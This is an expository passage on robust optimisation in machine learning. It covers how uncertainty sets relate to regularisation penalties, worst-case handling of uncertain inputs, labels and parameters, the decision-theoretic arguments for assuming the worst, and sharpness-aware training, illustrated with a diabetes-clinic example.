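Earlier robust classifiers mostly added an uncertainty set to a training problem that already had a penalty. Xu and colleagues show that the worst-case calculation leaves this penalty unchanged. If the existing penalty is c₁‖β‖∗ and the new set has a shared budget of c₂, the result is the ordinary hinge loss plus (c₁ + c₂)‖β‖∗. A problem with no penalty and a budget of c₁ + c₂ gives the same result.

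Suppose the clinic chooses c₁ = 2 by cross-validation, trying several coefficients and keeping the one that predicts best for patients left out of the fitting. It then adds a set with a budget of 1 to allow for errors in its glucose readings. The model is now protected against a budget of 3 instead of the intended 1. The left-out patients' readings contained the same kind of errors, so the cross-validated coefficient probably already accounted for them in part. The clinic should either drop the old penalty or choose its coefficient again with the set in place.

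An extra allowance makes more sense for errors that are absent from the left-out patients' data, such as those from a new instrument at another hospital. Even then, only the total matters, so the clinic should choose it directly. If the penalty and the uncertainty set use different norms, they do not combine into a single coefficient, but both still shrink the weights.

### When a penalty is only a bound

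*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) identifies when robust regression is equivalent to penalised regression. When the loss is a norm of the residual vector, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus a penalty, the largest possible norm of Δβ, where Δ is the error in the inputs and β is the coefficient vector. The bound is exact only if some allowed error both maximises the norm of Δβ and aligns Δβ with the residuals.

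The lasso set allows this, but the set in which every entry of the table can move by up to δ generally does not. The longest possible Δβ changes every residual by the same amount, δ‖β‖₁, so it is parallel to the residual vector only if all the residuals are equal in size. With two patients, ‖β‖₁ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the penalty bound for a residual vector of length 5 is about 5.283. The true worst case is 5.280 if the residuals are 3 and 4, but only 5.204 if they are 5 and 0.

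The gap can grow with the amount of data. For this set, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst case lies between the ordinary loss plus δ‖β‖₁ and the ordinary loss plus √n δ‖β‖₁. With 500 patients, the larger coefficient is about 22 times the smaller. They also show that, in some cases, the robust and penalised problems share no solution for any choice of coefficient.

Using absolute instead of squared errors can restore the equivalence with regularisation. The worst-case shift then adds δ‖β‖∗ to every patient's loss regardless of the residual, so the total increase is exactly a penalty on the size of β. With squared errors, the same shift adds more to a patient's loss when the residual is already large.

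| Allowed errors | Loss | Equivalent penalty | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature's column has ℓ₂ length at most c | length of residual vector | c‖β‖₁ | none |
| The whole table has ℓ₂ length at most c | length of residual vector | c‖β‖₂ | none |
| All patients' errors add up to at most c | total hinge loss | c‖β‖∗ | non-separable data |
| Each patient's error is at most δ | average absolute error | δ‖β‖∗ | none |
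| Each patient's error is at most δ | average squared error | none in general | |

### Perfect fits and zero models

The last row of the table is the worst-case loss derived at the start of this section. Its solutions often look like those of lasso or ridge. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the solutions on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. When each feature could move separately, the worst-case weights were almost indistinguishable from lasso's across a range of radii.

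The middle term of the expanded loss explains the resemblance. The outcome in this dataset, a measure of disease progression, is always positive. If the features average zero and the weights are small enough to keep every residual positive, the average residual equals the average outcome, which does not depend on β. The middle term is then a constant times ‖β‖₁, like a lasso penalty.

The differences appear at very small and very large radii. Suppose there are more features than patients and no patient's inputs are a weighted sum of the others'. Many choices of β then fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the worst-case loss for every radius up to

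δ̄ = 1/(n‖α‖∞)

where α is the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. At the other extreme, β = 0 is a solution exactly when δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. This zero model ignores its inputs and predicts 0 for everyone.

A single patient with x = 1 and y = 1 shows both effects. The worst-case loss is (|1 − β| + δ|β|)², and between β = 0 and β = 1 the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − δ)β. If δ is below 1, this is smallest at β = 1, which fits the data perfectly. If δ is above 1, it is smallest at β = 0. Both thresholds are at δ = 1 in this example, so the solution jumps from β = 1 to β = 0 as δ rises past 1.

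For the same patient, ridge gives β = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches 1 as λ shrinks and 0 as λ grows, without reaching either. Lasso gives β = 1 − λ/2 up to λ = 2 and zero from then on, so it also has a threshold at which the coefficient becomes zero. Neither method fits the data perfectly when λ is positive.

This is because, near a perfect fit, a small residual r adds only r² to the ridge and lasso losses, so shrinking the weights slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. In the worst-case loss, the middle term makes the increase from a residual proportional to |r| and to δ, while the reduction from smaller weights is proportional to δ². When δ is small enough, the increase is always larger than the reduction.

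In a simulation with 60 training points and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted radius. An earlier paper, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), showed the zero threshold on the diabetes data. With an ℓ₂ limit on the errors, all ten weights collapsed to zero at a radius of about 0.3, whereas ridge regression shrank them gradually.

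The uncertainty set allows for errors in the inputs but not in the labels. When its radius is below the threshold, the fitted model reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones.

### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

Worst-case fitting has a practical advantage over lasso in that δ can be chosen without knowing the scale of the noise in the outcomes. The usual error guarantee for lasso requires λ to grow in proportion to that scale, which the modeller rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for worst-case fitting when δ is larger than 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁, where ε is the vector of noise. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required δ stays the same. This threshold shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of data points.

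The remaining obstacle was computing time. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) wrote solvers for this loss and tested them on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. Their solver took less than five minutes to fit a model that predicts a trait of the plants, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. The model with a default radius did about as well as lasso with a coefficient tuned by cross-validation: they explained 35% and 38% of the variation in the trait, with almost completely overlapping uncertainty ranges.

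Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended the method to curved relationships. A kernel method applies a linear model to transformed features φ(x), of which there may be infinitely many. Finding the worst shift of x is then usually intractable, so they shift φ(x) instead. The worst squared error is again exact:

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ is its norm in the transformed space. Allowing every shift of φ(x) up to δ includes all the shifts of x that move φ(x) by no more than δ, so the formula is an upper bound on the worst case over those shifts. Their solver uses the fact that (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1. With η fixed for each training example, the problem is a weighted ridge regression, and the solver alternates between solving it and updating η.

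On Abalone, a standard regression dataset, this method with a radius proportional to 1/√n and cross-validated kernel ridge regression both had an R² of 0.57 on unaltered data. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) When an attacker could move each test input by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.1, R² was 0.39 for this method and 0.26 for kernel ridge regression. A larger fixed radius gave more protection against the strongest attack, in which every feature could move by 0.1, but reduced R² on unaltered data to 0.38.

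Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a fixed radius for protection against attacks and, for ordinary prediction, one that shrinks as the dataset grows. The shrinking radius works as a penalty coefficient. It cannot represent measurement errors, because they do not get smaller when a clinic enrols more patients.

### Robustness as an explanation of generalisation

The traditional explanation for why regularised models do well on new data is that the penalty limits how complex a model can be, and so how closely it can fit noise. Xu and colleagues offer another explanation, which treats the test data as a perturbed copy of the training data.

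Draw equal numbers of training and test patients from the same population. Pair each test patient, where possible, with a different training patient who has the same label and whose input is within a distance c. The test patient's loss is then at most the training patient's loss plus c‖β‖₂. Count every unpaired test patient as an error, and let γ be their share. Since a misclassified patient has a hinge loss of at least 1,

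test error rate ≤ γ + c‖β‖₂ + average training loss

A regularised support vector machine minimises the last two terms. As the sample grows, γ tends to zero for any fixed c. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that, with a rich enough kernel and with c shrinking slowly enough, the classifier approaches the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. They conclude that regularised support vector machines generalise well because they are robust.

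The proof is sound, but it gives little reassurance at realistic sample sizes. To show that γ shrinks, it divides the space of inputs into cells so small that any two patients in a cell are within c of each other, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and c = 0.5, there are seven cells along each feature, or about 282 million for each label. The bound on the chance that 10% of patients go unpaired stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the clinic has more than 300 billion patients. Regularised models work with far fewer patients, so this argument cannot fully explain why they work.

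The corresponding proof for lasso has a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues require c to shrink slowly enough that n × cᵖ⁺¹ tends to infinity, where p is the number of features. In standard lasso theory, c shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is too fast for this proof even with two features.

A counterexample from Xu and colleagues shows that the penalty alone does not ensure low test error. They use a kernel that treats any two different inputs as completely dissimilar, so every new patient is equally far from all the training patients in the transformed space. The support vector machine can still fit the training data and keeps its robust interpretation, but its test error stays as high as 50% however much data it gets. The robustness explanation therefore depends on new patients resembling old ones in the space where the modeller defines the uncertainty set.

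A more basic objection is that a matching set is too easy to find. Any norm h used as a penalty has one, which contains every table of errors Δ for which ‖Δv‖₂ ≤ λh(v) for all v. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that the worst-case loss over this set is the ordinary loss plus λh(β). The set is defined using the penalty, so the result holds for every norm, whether or not the data contain errors of that kind. They anticipate this objection for lasso, and show that its set also follows from a penalty that counts the non-zero weights. But that derivation starts from a preference for models with few features and uses no measurements of the errors.

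The penalty depends on both the uncertainty set and whether the modeller assumes the worst or the most favourable errors within it. In *The Trimmed Lasso*, Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017) study a set in which at most k features contain errors. Assuming the worst errors gives a penalty on the k largest weights, whereas assuming the most favourable errors, in a problem with one further penalty term, gives a penalty on all the other weights. For weights of 5, 3 and 1 with k = 1, the worst-case penalty is proportional to 5 and the most favourable one to 3 + 1 = 4.

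The equivalence is more informative when the modeller measures the errors first and derives the penalty from them. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences to choose the norm and the coefficient. A model fitted with this penalty could predict badly, so good predictions would be some evidence for the explanation.

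The clinic's glucose bias shows how much a convenient uncertainty set can differ from the real errors. If the instrument reads 7% high for all 500 patients, the glucose column changes by 7% of its length. With typical readings of about 7 millimoles per litre, a lasso set large enough to include this change also includes an error of about 11 in one patient's reading and none in anyone else's. The real bias is a single unknown number between −6% and +7%. For any given weights, the average squared error is a convex function of that number, so it is largest at one end of the range. The clinic can therefore find the worst-case fit by minimising the larger of the losses at −6% and +7%, with no penalty term.

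## Uncertain labels, and whether to assume the worst

Robust optimisation can protect a model against wrong labels as well as wrong inputs. The worst case is often easier to compute for labels, because they enter the loss more simply than inputs do. It is harder to decide whether to plan for the worst case, because a pessimist and an optimist can draw opposite conclusions from the same missing label.

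### At most Γ wrong labels

*Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) applies the budget of uncertainty to labels by allowing any of the training labels to be wrong, up to a total of Γ. With labels coded as −1 and +1, patient i's signed score is mᵢ = yᵢ(xᵢ·β + b). The score is positive when the model classifies the patient correctly, and flipping the label reverses its sign.

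Logistic regression, a linear classifier that also estimates probabilities, has the loss log(1 + e^−m). Flipping a label changes this loss by

log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^−m) = m

Flipping a label therefore does the most damage for patients whom the model classifies correctly with the highest scores. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the sum of the Γ largest positive mᵢ. Each mᵢ is linear in β and b, so the added sum is convex, and so is the whole problem. Because the sum grows with the scores, it discourages large weights, much as a regularisation penalty does. *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties* (2024) applies the same set to models of choices between several options.

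The support vector machine is harder to fit this way because the increase in hinge loss when a label flips is not a convex function of the signed score, m. The flip changes the loss from max(0, 1 − m) to max(0, 1 + m), so the increase is 0, 2 and 3 at scores of 0, 1 and 2. A convex function with the same values at 0 and 2 could be at most 1.5 at 1. Bertsimas and colleagues handle this with binary variables that indicate which side of the hinge each patient is on. The result is a mixed-integer problem, which can take far longer to solve.

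The binary variables are avoidable, however. For any fixed set of flips, the total hinge loss is convex in β and b, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex. The worst-case loss is the smallest value of

Γq + Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0, tᵢ ≥ 1 − mᵢ, tᵢ ≥ 1 + mᵢ − q and q ≥ 0

and all these constraints are linear. For the three patients in the earlier hinge-loss example, with signed scores of 3, 0.5 and −1, the ordinary loss is 2.5. With Γ = 1, the worst flip is that of the patient at 3, which raises the total to 6.5. The formula gives the same answer with q = 4 and t = (0, 0.5, 2).

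An optimistic method changes labels to reduce the loss rather than increase it. In *A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020), training the support vector machine includes choosing which labels to correct. If one of the three patients' labels could be changed without penalty, the method would change that of the misclassified patient at −1, and the loss would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. The minimum of several convex functions is generally not convex, so the binary decisions remain, and the optimistic problem is computationally harder here than the worst-case one.

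### Labels recorded as intervals

Some labels are vague rather than wrong. A doctor who grades retinal damage from 1 to 5 might write "between 2 and 4" for a poor photograph. If the interval has midpoint c and half-width w, the largest possible error of a prediction ŷ is |ŷ − c| + w, and the smallest is max(0, |ŷ − c| − w).

Squaring the largest error gives (|ŷ − c| + w)², which resembles the worst-case loss for input errors, with w in place of δ‖β‖∗. But w does not depend on the weights, so this loss does not penalize their size. The middle term of the expanded square, 2w|ŷ − c|, gives the vaguest labels the most influence.

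Suppose the doctor gives one patient a grade of 1 and cannot grade the other's photograph, so the second interval runs from 1 to 5. The clinic fits a single number to both patients by squared error. Using the midpoint, 3, for the second patient gives a fit of 2. The pessimist's fit is 3 and the optimist's is 1. The second photograph provides no information about the grade, yet including it puts the pessimist's fit two grades above the only grade the doctor gave. With absolute errors, the interval's width would only add a constant to the worst-case error, so vague labels would gain no extra influence.

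Sadeghi, De Angelis and Patelli (2019), in *Efficient Training of Interval Neural Networks for Imprecise Training Data*, train networks that predict a band, ŷ(x) ± h, instead of a single number. Each training label is an interval, c ± w, and they look for the narrowest band that contains all of these intervals by minimising the largest value of |ŷ(x) − c| + w over the training examples. If all the intervals are equally wide, using them instead of their centres increases h by w but doesn't change the best network.

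Intervals in the inputs are harder to handle, because the worst point inside an interval depends on the network. Sadeghi and colleagues treat the network as linear across each interval. If feature j may differ from its midpoint by wⱼ, the output can then move by

Σ wⱼ|∂ŷ/∂xⱼ|

which is the dual-norm formula with the network's gradient in place of fixed weights. The approximation can miss the true worst case if the network curves sharply within an interval.

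They therefore check the trained band on separate test data. In a simulation with intervals in both the inputs and the labels, one of 250 test examples fell outside the band. From this they calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 3.6% of new examples from the same source would fall outside it. This bound holds even if the training went badly. The method covers only regression, where the label is a number.

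### Enclosing every possible model

Robust fitting selects one model. Another approach keeps the ordinary training procedure and works out every model it could have produced from data within the uncertainty set. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, give the example of a company that sets salaries with a model trained on its current staff. The model gives a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. If discrimination has distorted some of the training salaries, a model trained on plausibly corrected data could give any salary from $68,000 to $83,000.

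For least squares with uncertain labels, this range is exact and easy to compute, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights depend only on the inputs. Suppose the clinic grades a patient's eye damage in years 0, 1 and 2, fits a straight line and predicts the grade in year 3. The prediction is

ŷ = −(2/3)y₀ + (1/3)y₁ + (4/3)y₂

If each grade may be wrong by up to 0.3, the prediction can move by up to 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.7. If only one grade is wrong, it can move by at most 0.4. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies the reverse problem for classifiers, which is to find the smallest number of training labels that would have to change to reverse a given decision. Someone could use that number to contest the decision. If the clinic's prediction is 0.5 below the threshold for treatment, one wrong grade cannot explain the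 refusal, but two can, since together they can move the prediction by 0.6.

Enclosing all the possible models is harder than finding the range of one prediction. In the example, the line's slope can move by 0.3 and its value at year 0 by 0.4. Treating these as unrelated intervals would allow the prediction for year 3 to move by 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3, almost twice the true figure. The true figure is smaller because the same three errors affect both parameters, and some of their effects cancel.

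In *Learning from Uncertain Data*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) track this cancellation with a zonotope, a shape made by adding fixed vectors to a centre, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. In the clinic's example, each unknown number is the error in one grade divided by 0.3, and the zonotope gives the correct range of 0.7. When the inputs are uncertain too, the errors multiply one another, so Zhu and colleagues replace the products with a slightly larger zonotope. They prove that for ridge regression the result contains every possible model.

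They tested the method on two regression datasets, counting a prediction as robust if its range of possible values was narrower than a set fraction of the range of labels. With larger label errors, intervals failed to certify most predictions as robust, while zonotopes could still certify all of them. A larger ridge penalty made more predictions robust, since it pulls all the possible weights towards zero. The method does not extend easily beyond linear models.

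For neural networks, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes, at each step of gradient descent, a region that contains every value the parameters could have reached. The final region is certain to contain every possible model, but it may also contain many that training could not produce, because each step can make the region larger than necessary.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write all of training and testing as one mixed-integer problem, so that the worst case can be computed exactly. With 100 training points and a linear classifier, their solver found the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100. For six or more flips, the solver ran out of time and gave only a bound. The step-by-step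 methods could not guarantee any test accuracy above 0% in these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. The exact result applies only to one starting point and one order of the training data.

### The argument for the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case criterion in the 1940s, treating a statistical decision as a game against nature. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he considered it reasonable when no prior distribution is known. The argument assumes that the truth lies in a known set, that no probability distribution over that set is justified, and that a choice should be judged by what it guarantees. Under these assumptions, the modeller should choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss.

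The guarantee no longer applies if the true labels fall outside the assumed set. If a doctor has a 10% chance of mislabeling each of 500 patients, independently, 50 labels will be wrong on average, but more than 50 will be wrong nearly half the time. To cover the errors with 99% probability, Γ, the maximum number of wrong labels the set allows, must be about 66. That larger set also includes cases where all 66 errors fall on the patients where they do the most damage, which almost never happens with random mistakes.

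Even people who agree about the facts may choose different sets of possible labels. Meyer and colleagues point out that a company could account for the same pay gap by raising women's recorded salaries or by lowering men's. The choice affects which predictions count as robust.

Bayesians object that a prior is always available, because a person's willingness to bet reveals a probability for any unknown fact. They can add that the worst-case choice is often optimal under some prior. For example, the clinic's correction for instrument bias, 0.5, is also optimal for someone certain that the bias is either −6% or +7%, with equal probability. A modeller who refuses to name a distribution may therefore make the same choice as someone who holds a very implausible one.

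The Bayesian's difficulty is justifying the prior. Destercke's *Learning with uncertain data* describes a doctor who knows that a patient has Alzheimer's disease but cannot tell which of three degrees of severity it has reached. Equal probabilities give each degree 1/3. If someone then divides one of the milder degrees into two, equal probabilities become 1/4 each, and the probability of the most severe degree falls from 1/3 to 1/4 without any new evidence. The Bayesian can keep the 1/3 and split only the divided degree's share, but must then justify treating the original three degrees as equally likely.

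Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler took a middle position in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). Their decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and the same as Wald's criterion when it contains every distribution over the possible states.

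They derive this rule from axioms about preferences. The most distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a correct guess of the colour drawn pays $1. Betting on either colour guarantees an expected payoff of only $0, because the urn may contain none of that colour. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an expected payoff of $0.50 whatever the urn contains. The axiom allows a person who is indifferent between the two colours to prefer the coin, whereas an indifferent Bayesian gains nothing by tossing it. The axioms show that such caution can be consistent, but not that everyone should be cautious or which distributions belong in the set.

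Someone who wants a guarantee can also measure it by regret instead of loss. The regret of a choice is its loss minus the smallest loss any available option would have had in the same circumstances. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the clinic is choosing between models A and B, and later considers a third model, C.

| Model | Loss if labels are reliable | Loss if labels are unreliable | Worst-case loss | Maximum regret, A and B only | Maximum regret, all three |
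|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 10 | | 9 |

Between A and B, the worst-case criterion selects B, which does slightly better if the labels are unreliable but much worse if they are reliable. Minimax regret selects A, which seems more sensible because both models have high loss if the labels are unreliable. Adding C makes minimax regret switch from A to B, even though C has the largest maximum regret, while the worst-case criterion still selects B. A modeller has to decide whether it is worse to give up much better performance when the labels are reliable or to let an irrelevant alternative change the choice. The two criteria agree in the clinic's instrument-bias problem because, for every possible bias, some correction achieves zero loss.

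With uncertain training labels, the guarantee is also limited to the training patients. It bounds the loss under their true labels but doesn't cover how the model performs on new patients.

### A patient whose label is unknown

Suppose the clinic has lost one patient's retinal photograph, so the label could be −1 or +1. Let s be the model's score for this patient, with s = 0 on the decision boundary. We can handle the unknown label in logistic regression in at least four ways.

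| Treatment of the missing label | Loss | At s = 0 | At s = 2 | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: the worse label | log(1 + e^\|s\|) | 0.69 | 2.13 | pulls it towards the patient |
| Average of the two losses | log(1 + e^−\|s\|) + \|s\|/2 | 0.69 | 1.13 | pulls it more weakly |
| Likelihood of "−1 or +1" | −log 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Optimist: the better label | log(1 + e^−\|s\|) | 0.69 | 0.13 | pushes it away |

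The pessimist's loss is smallest on the boundary, where the model favors neither label. The optimist's loss is largest there, so the optimist prefers a model that places this patient far from the boundary, on either side. *Uncertain data in learning* (Destercke, 2022) illustrates an extreme case in which the two approaches produce models at right angles to each other.

Averaging the two losses also pulls the boundary towards the patient, but the pull fades as the boundary gets close. With the worst-case loss, the pull never falls below half the strongest pull a labelled patient can exert. If the model is fitted by likelihood instead, the patient has no effect on the boundary, because the model's probabilities for the two labels always add up to 1. That seems right for a lost photograph unless the clinic has some further reason to favour one boundary over another.

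Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, argues that the model's assumptions can supply such a reason. If several labels are intervals, a straight line passes through all of them, and the true relation is assumed to be linear, then label values near that line are more plausible than values scattered across the intervals. The optimistic loss uses this by choosing the model and the most favourable label values together. Hüllermeier calls this data disambiguation. He objects to methods that train a model on every possible dataset and treat all the resulting models as equally plausible. His objection also applies to the enclosures described above if a reader treats every model in them as equally plausible, but not if the reader takes them only as a guarantee that no possible model lies outside.

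Some experiments support optimism. Destercke reports experiments that replaced each training label with a set of probability distributions and assigned no loss to predictions inside the set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy was 93%, the same as with a single distribution per label. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.13.

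But disambiguation relies on the model's assumptions being correct. A very flexible model can fit some favourable choice of labels almost anywhere, so optimism may only confirm what the model already predicts. Destercke therefore recommends optimism when the class of models contains a good predictor without being too flexible, and the process that hides the labels is not designed to mislead. He recommends pessimism when an adversary may have influenced the data, or when the modeller needs a guarantee that holds in every scenario.

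He also recommends pessimism when the set describes a range of situations the model must handle, rather than ignorance about a single fact. If hospitals with differently biased instruments will all use the clinic's model, several of the possible biases will occur, and a model that does badly under one of them will harm patients. The lost photograph had only one true label, so a model that hedges between the two possible labels protects against a case that never happened.

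If the clinic knows why labels are missing, it can model that process. For example, bleeding inside the eye, a complication of diabetic eye disease, can make a photograph unreadable. An unreadable photograph is therefore evidence of damage, and the clinic can estimate how strong that evidence is by re-examining some of these patients. An optimistic method would instead label such a patient healthy whenever the model already predicted healthy.

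## Uncertain model parameters

A model's parameters can be uncertain even when every input and label is correct. The weights of the clinic's model depend on which 500 patients the clinic happened to enrol, how the analyst splits the data for validation and, for a neural network, the random starting values. Refitting the model to the same patients can therefore give different weights. The weights in use may also differ from the fitted ones, because a device rounds them to save memory or because analogue hardware adds noise when it reads them.

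*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) treats uncertainty about a model's parameters as epistemic and reducible with more data, but more data does not reduce rounding errors. If a device stores each weight to one decimal place, the weight can be off by up to 0.05, and only a more precise format reduces this error. Hardware noise that changes with every reading is aleatoric.

### Why least squares needs no change

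Smaller weights β protect a linear model against input errors, but not against parameter errors. A parameter error δ shifts the prediction for input x by x·δ, which does not depend on β.

In least squares, the ordinary fit is in fact already the worst-case fit, provided the set of possible errors does not depend on the weights and is symmetric, meaning that it contains −δ whenever it contains δ. To see why, let β̂ be the least-squares fit and r its residual vector, and write any other fit as β̂ + u. The residuals have zero inner product with every column of X, so

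‖y − X(β̂ + u + δ)‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖Xu‖² + ‖Xδ‖² + 2(Xu)·(Xδ)

Changing δ to −δ reverses the sign of the last term and leaves the others unchanged. The squared error is therefore at least ‖r‖² + ‖Xu‖² + ‖Xδ‖² for at least one of δ and −δ. At the least-squares fit, the squared error is ‖r‖² + ‖Xδ‖² for both, so moving away from that fit raises the worst case by at least ‖Xu‖².

Suppose two patients have inputs 1 and 2 and outcomes 3 and 4, and the model has a single weight. The least-squares weight is 2.2, with a squared error of 0.8. If the stored weight can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the squared error is at most 0.85. With a chosen weight of 2.1, the stored weight could be 2.0, which gives a squared error of 1.

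Errors proportional to the weights can change which weights are best. Multiplying the weight on glucose by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying every patient's glucose reading by 1.1, so large weights again make predictions more sensitive to errors. Take two patients with inputs (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1) and outcomes 1 and 0.5. The weights (3, −2) fit both exactly, but if each weight can be off by 10%, they might become 3.3 and −1.8, with a squared error of 0.25. The weights (2, −1) are safer because, although their squared error is 0.04 as fitted, it is at most 0.13 with the same percentage errors.

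### Sharp and flat minima

The least-squares proof works because the squared error of a linear model curves by the same amount everywhere. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and may rise steeply around one and gently around another. Suppose fit A has a training loss of 0.10 and fit B has a loss of 0.12, but a small parameter error can raise A's loss to 0.50 and an error of the same size can raise B's only to 0.15. A is the better fit under ordinary training, but B is better under worst-case fitting. Researchers call a minimum like A sharp and one like B flat.

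Flat minima attract interest mainly because of the idea, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s, that models at flat minima predict better on new data. One argument, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) summarises, is that a model at a flat minimum still works when its parameters are stored with fewer digits, so it has a shorter description and is simpler in that sense.

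Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this idea into a training method, usually known as SAM. Apart from an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters, it solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

The inner maximum has no exact formula for a network, so SAM approximates it. For a small ε, L(θ + ε) is close to L(θ) + ε·g, where g is the gradient of the loss at θ. Maximizing this approximation is another dual-norm problem, and the worst error is ε = ρg/‖g‖₂. For example, if g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, then ε = (0.03, 0.04). SAM then calculates a second gradient at θ + ε and uses it to take the usual training step from θ. Calculating two gradients roughly doubles the computation per step.

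The straight-line approximation finds a bad parameter error, but not necessarily the worst one, so SAM gives no guarantees about the trained network. Foret and colleagues also ignored that ε changes with θ. When they corrected for this in an initial experiment, the results got worse, which suggests that the method's success may not depend on solving the worst-case problem accurately.

They tested SAM on standard image collections, and allowed ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data to make up for SAM's extra computation. With one large network, SAM reduced the test error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also handled wrong training labels about as well as methods designed for that purpose. All these tests used the parameters exactly as trained, so they show better predictions on new photographs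 but don't measure protection against rounding or hardware noise.

Foret and colleagues motivated the method with a bound showing that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst-case training loss plus a term that increases with ‖θ‖²/ρ². The term's exact form depends heavily on the details of the proof, so they replaced it with the ordinary penalty.

### Perturbing inputs and weights together

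Adversarial training protects a classifier against small, deliberate changes to its inputs by training it on the most damaging changes an attack can find, but it tends to overfit. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a network that classified 84% of attacked training photographs correctly but 43% of attacked test photographs.

The remedy it proposes is to perturb the weights as well:

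1. Change each photograph in a batch, within the allowed radius, to increase its loss.
2. Find one change v to the weights that increases the average loss on all the changed photographs.
3. Calculate the gradient at θ + v, take a training step, and subtract v again.

The size of v in each layer is at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, typically 0.5% or 1%. Finding v added only about 8% to the training time, because it takes one gradient calculation on top of the ten already needed to find the changes to the photographs.

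On CIFAR-100, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy from 27.2% to 30.7% at the best point in training, and from 20.8% to 30.3% at the end. The larger gain at the end fits the explanation in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) that the method helps mainly by preventing overfitting. Random weight changes had to be about 200 times as large to flatten the loss as much, and they did not improve robust accuracy.

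The loss was flattest at γ = 2%, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and the test photographs. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* suggests that a network has limited capacity, and that defending against large weight errors leaves less capacity for defending against changed inputs.

### Does flatness explain good predictions?

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness can change when the predictions do not. For example, a network with output b × max(0, ax) gives the same output for every x whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. But at x = 1, an error of 0.1 in b raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second. Increasing a and reducing b to match can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. Flatness measured this way therefore cannot by itself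 explain why a network predicts well.

Limiting errors in proportion to each layer's weights removes this particular problem. A 1% error in both a and b raises the output to 1.0201 in either version of the network. Adversarial weight perturbation uses relative limits partly for this reason.

The objection also matters less when the parameter errors are real. If a chip adds noise of up to 0.1 to every weight, the network with a = 10 really is more fragile, and rescaling it to a = b = 1 protects it without reducing its accuracy.

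Flatness can also come from overconfidence. With logistic loss, a patient with a signed score of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and an error that lowers the score by 0.5 raises the loss to 0.20. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten raises the score to 20, where the same error barely changes the loss. The larger weights give the same predicted classes, including any mistakes the model has learned from wrong labels. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) uses this effect to show that arbitrarily flat solutions can badly overfit noisy labels. In its experiments, however, gradient descent did not reach such solutions, especially with many training examples.

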